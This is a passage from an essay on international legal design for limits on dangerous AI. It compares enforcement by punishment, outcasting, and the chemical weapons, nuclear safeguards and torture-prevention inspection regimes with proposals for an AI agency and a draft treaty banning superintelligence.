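Strong enforcement may also keep states from joining. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021), Chesterman wrote, "Stricter laws would have fewer adherents; more robust institutions fewer members." Consistent with this, only about 95 of the roughly 175 parties to the Convention against Torture have accepted its protocol on preventive visits, and China, Russia and the United States are not among them. But the visits may not be what kept the others out, since some governments may lack the money or the interest.

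Another danger is that high compliance may mean only that states promised little more than they would have done anyway. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), the best-known work on enforcement and ambition, makes this argument. It replies to a group of scholars who observed in the early 1990s that states usually comply with treaties although hardly anyone punishes violations, and who concluded that enforcement matters little. The paper objects that states choose which treaties to make. It compares the scholars' mistake to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes, since an orchestra that has stopped rehearsing may play as cleanly as before because it has switched to easier pieces. The paper defines the depth of cooperation as the difference between what states promise and what they would have done anyway.

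They illustrate the point with two countries that charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. In any single period, a country does better by cheating while the other keeps its word. The treaty holds only if the victim then raises its own tariffs for long enough that cheating does not pay:

gain from cheating once ≤ loss per period of punishment × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

Here n is the number of periods the punishment lasts, and δ is the value a country places on the next period relative to the present one. With δ at 0.95, a tariff cut of 5 per cent requires a two-period punishment. Even endless punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

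The calculation, which uses figures from a model rather than actual trade data, shows that weak enforcement limits how much the members can credibly promise. It does not show that enforcement reduces membership, but a negotiator has to worry about both. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* recommends red lines partly because they are the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. That is a real advantage, but Downs and colleagues would want to know how far such a limit departs from what governments already intend to do.

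They were writing about trade, arms and pollution, but their model has a harsher implication for the most dangerous AI. Punishment deters cheating only if there are later periods in which to punish. If cheating once could give a country a decisive military advantage, or lead it to lose control of a system that then killed everyone, nobody could punish it afterwards, so the threat of punishment would not work. The agreement would have to detect preparations for cheating. It could start without most of the world's governments, but it would need the few that could build such a system. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

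### Exclusion instead of courts

Norms can also influence behaviour without any court. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) describes how a group can enforce its rules without police by denying rule-breakers the benefits of cooperation. A state that wins a case at the World Trade Organization, for example, may get permission to withdraw trade concessions from the loser. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade in the chemicals it controls with states outside the treaty.

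Outcasting is promising for AI because advanced chips are hard to make and easy to withhold. It also works against companies, since a supplier can cut off a laboratory as easily as a country. This responds to a question raised in Opinio Juris' *The Sovereigntist Premise of Hathaway and Shapiro's Outcasting* (2011), which is whether the theory is limited by its assumption that state sovereignty is the foundation of international law.

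Hathaway and Shapiro themselves list three limits of outcasting: it relies on the benefits of cooperation, favours the powerful over the weak and is nonviolent. The first two are serious here. A country that makes its own chips has little to fear from a chip embargo, and a country that expects advanced AI to make it rich may not care about losing trade. Lennart Finke (2026) makes a related point in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He thinks great powers would keep such an agreement mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation is especially valuable if countries with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which he considers uncertain.

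Studies of human rights treaties, most of which are weakly enforced, have had mixed results. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), by Oona Hathaway, who later helped develop the outcasting theory, compared 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records than those that had not. But after Hathaway controlled for factors such as wealth and war, ratification was often associated with a worse record than expected, except in full democracies. One possible reason is that a government can ratify a treaty to relieve pressure without changing what it does. Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks objected in 2003 that her measures were unreliable, partly because a country that opens up to scrutiny may look worse only because more abuses are reported.

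Beth Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), accounted more fully for the differences between governments that ratify treaties and those that do not. She used features such as a country's ratification procedure to separate a treaty's effect from the reasons for joining it. The Convention against Torture appeared to reduce torture mainly in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, where local activists and lawyers had both a reason to invoke the treaty and some chance of success. Simmons's study is better designed, and its result partly supports the objection, since treaties can work without an international court. But some of the effect depends on national courts.

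Neither study offers much reassurance about catastrophic AI. A treaty that cuts torture by a fifth is a success, but a limit on uncontrollable AI would fail even if it prevented four disasters out of five. The treaties also worked slowly, through domestic politics, on governments that were harming their own people, whereas a secret training run may have no victims to organise a protest until it is too late.

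### Discretion

An enforcer who can stop AI projects may start to weigh their benefits, and an absolute limit is supposed to rule out that weighing. In 2012 the International Court of Justice refused to let national judges balance interests case by case, although it did so to protect immunity. Suppose an inspector finds that a training run exceeds the limit, and the company replies that the model would probably discover a cancer drug. If the inspector is allowed to consider that reply, the limit becomes one consideration among several.

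The obvious remedy is to have inspectors judge only whether a project crosses the line, not whether its benefits justify it, and to require them to stop any project that does cross it. This works best if the line is a number, though a number is only a proxy for the danger. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what AI systems can do, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before it is trained. The number must also change as methods improve, so someone needs discretion to revise it. It would be reasonable to make the limit quicker to tighten than to loosen, because a catastrophe cannot be corrected the way a mistaken delay can.

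### Chemical weapons, nuclear material and prisons

Several treaties already combine an important prohibition with access agreed in advance. Writers on AI themselves make the comparisons with nuclear and chemical weapons. The comparison with prison visits is an inference from the law on torture.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any party can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another party's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's Executive Council vote within twelve hours to stop it. The accused state must let inspectors into the site within four and a half days of their arrival in the country, though it may cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons.

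The design is impressive, but no government appears ever to have used it, even when there were grounds for suspicion. Investigators blamed Syria for a sarin attack in 2017, four years after it joined the treaty and promised to give up its stockpile. After the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, 45 states put formal questions to Russia in 2021 but did not demand an inspection. A government that makes an accusation may reveal its intelligence sources, provoke a counter-demand and look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The treaty's routine inspections have worked much better. According to the *Global Call*, inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. An AI agreement should therefore rely mainly on routine inspections, which no government has to request.

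Nuclear safeguards follow that approach. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check regularly that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The checks originally focused on what states declared, and Iraq ran a secret programme alongside its declared one until the Gulf War of 1991. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that detecting the secret programme depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. In 1997 the IAEA introduced a voluntary protocol that gives it wider access.

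North Korea exposed a worse problem, the IAEA's lack of power to act on a warning. In 1993 the agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites because it suspected that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, thirteen years after the request. As Chesterman explains, the agency has about 2,500 staff, less than a quarter as many as Tokyo's fire department, and in extreme cases it depends on the UN Security Council, where a veto can block action.

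The system has still done better than many expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Safeguards are part of the reason, along with American security guarantees and the cost of building a bomb.

The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, in force since 2006, goes further on access. A UN subcommittee can visit any place of detention in a member country without permission for each visit, and can speak to prisoners in private. Each country must also set up its own visiting body. Nobody has to accuse the government first, which avoids the difficulty with challenge inspections. But the subcommittee can only make recommendations, and its reports normally stay confidential unless the government agrees to publish them. It suspended a visit to Australia in October 2022 because officials in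 two states had blocked its access, and cancelled it four months later.

Such visits seem to reduce torture, but only modestly. In *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), Richard Carver and Lisa Handley compared 16 countries over thirty years. Safeguards in the first hours of detention, such as prompt access to a lawyer, reduced torture most, followed by prosecuting torturers. Independent monitoring had a smaller effect. An AI inspector might likewise achieve less than a rule that makes the dangerous step difficult.

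### An international AI agency

Chesterman modelled his proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency on the IAEA. Countries would share in the benefits of AI if they accepted a few red lines, mainly against autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and against systems that nobody could control or contain. States would also have to ensure that every AI system could be traced to an owner, operator or manufacturer. The agency would set standards, share information about rogue systems and coordinate emergency responses. A board of selected member states would supervise it, because a smaller body that meets often can act more effectively than an annual assembly.

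The proposal includes a forum and some access to evidence, but the agency could not stop a project itself. Chesterman leaves that to governments and, if necessary, the Security Council. He also acknowledges that the nuclear comparison works best for weapons that are expensive to build and difficult to hide. He expected AI weapons to be neither, and doubted that governments would agree on much before AI had shown its destructive power. In his 2026 essay, he writes that the red lines are still missing, especially against uncontrollable AI.

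### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written the most detailed AI treaty of this kind. Their draft bans building superintelligence, defined as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It uses the amount of computation as a practical test. The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, except for authorised uses such as medicine, and would require approval for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

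The order of events matters most. Before a run that needs approval can begin, inspectors representing the United States and China must be present and consent in writing. They can examine the code and data, and the treaty's technical body can pause the run later if the model behaves worryingly. Ferrini had to win a lawsuit before anyone could act against Germany. Under the treaty, the developer has to satisfy the inspectors first, and the run cannot start if they do nothing.

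| Design | Who decides | Access to evidence | Power to stop conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons treaty | council of member states | routine visits, and any site on request | none, but can recommend sanctions |
| Nuclear safeguards | board of member states | mainly declared sites | none, but can refer to the Security Council |
| Torture protocol | independent experts | any place of detention | none |
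| Chesterman's agency | board of member states | standards, tracing and shared information | left to governments |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | United States and China | code, data and chips | approval before training, and pauses |

The draft is weaker on secret projects. It borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention and shortens the deadline for access to 24 hours. But it requires the Executive Council to approve each inspection by consensus, and the council's first members are the United States and China. China alone could therefore stop an inspection in China, whereas stopping one under the chemical weapons treaty takes a large majority. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* concludes from the nuclear record that AI governance should prevent powerful actors from shielding themselves, but this clause would let them do so. The drafters would probably answer that neither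 country would join without a veto, and that each would go on spying on the other. A fair compromise might let either country demand a few inspections a year that the other could not veto.

Hidden capacity is a wider problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that proposals for AI agreements concentrate on keeping known chips under control and pay less attention to finding unknown ones or preventing their purchase. The draft does better than most, since it would use intelligence agencies to locate existing chips. But it also relies on dangerous training continuing to require a lot of computation. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year, according to figures cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and would then need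 no approval. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, but that research would be much harder to monitor than a building full of chips.

The draft also has a weakness under the law of peremptory norms. As a last resort, Article XII would let members sabotage, seize or bomb facilities used to develop superintelligence, even in countries that never joined. It relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Since the prohibition of aggression is peremptory, a country whose data centre had been bombed could argue that the whole agreement was void, including the inspections. The drafters could reply that Article XII allows only necessary and proportionate action, and that judges should read it consistently with the Charter where possible. It would be safer to leave Article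 XII out. Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement might not need to mention such actions explicitly.

### Leaving the agreement

Consent given in advance is worth little if a government can easily withdraw it. The draft lets a member leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, wording also found in arms-control treaties. Before leaving, the member must give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them.

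Finke recommends a notice period of only four months for withdrawal, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. That is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of a sample of 86 treaties. He wants members to be able to respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up, and he worries that states will break the agreement if leaving it is too hard. He may be right that great powers would insist on a period this short, but a country that can resume development four months after giving notice has accepted a pause more than an absolute limit.

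Peremptory rank would help if a state left an AI agreement. A state that left the Genocide Convention would still be forbidden to commit genocide, because the prohibition is also customary law. Similarly, if states accepted a peremptory norm against building uncontrollable AI, a country that left the agreement would still be bound by the prohibition, though it would no longer have to admit the agreement's inspectors.
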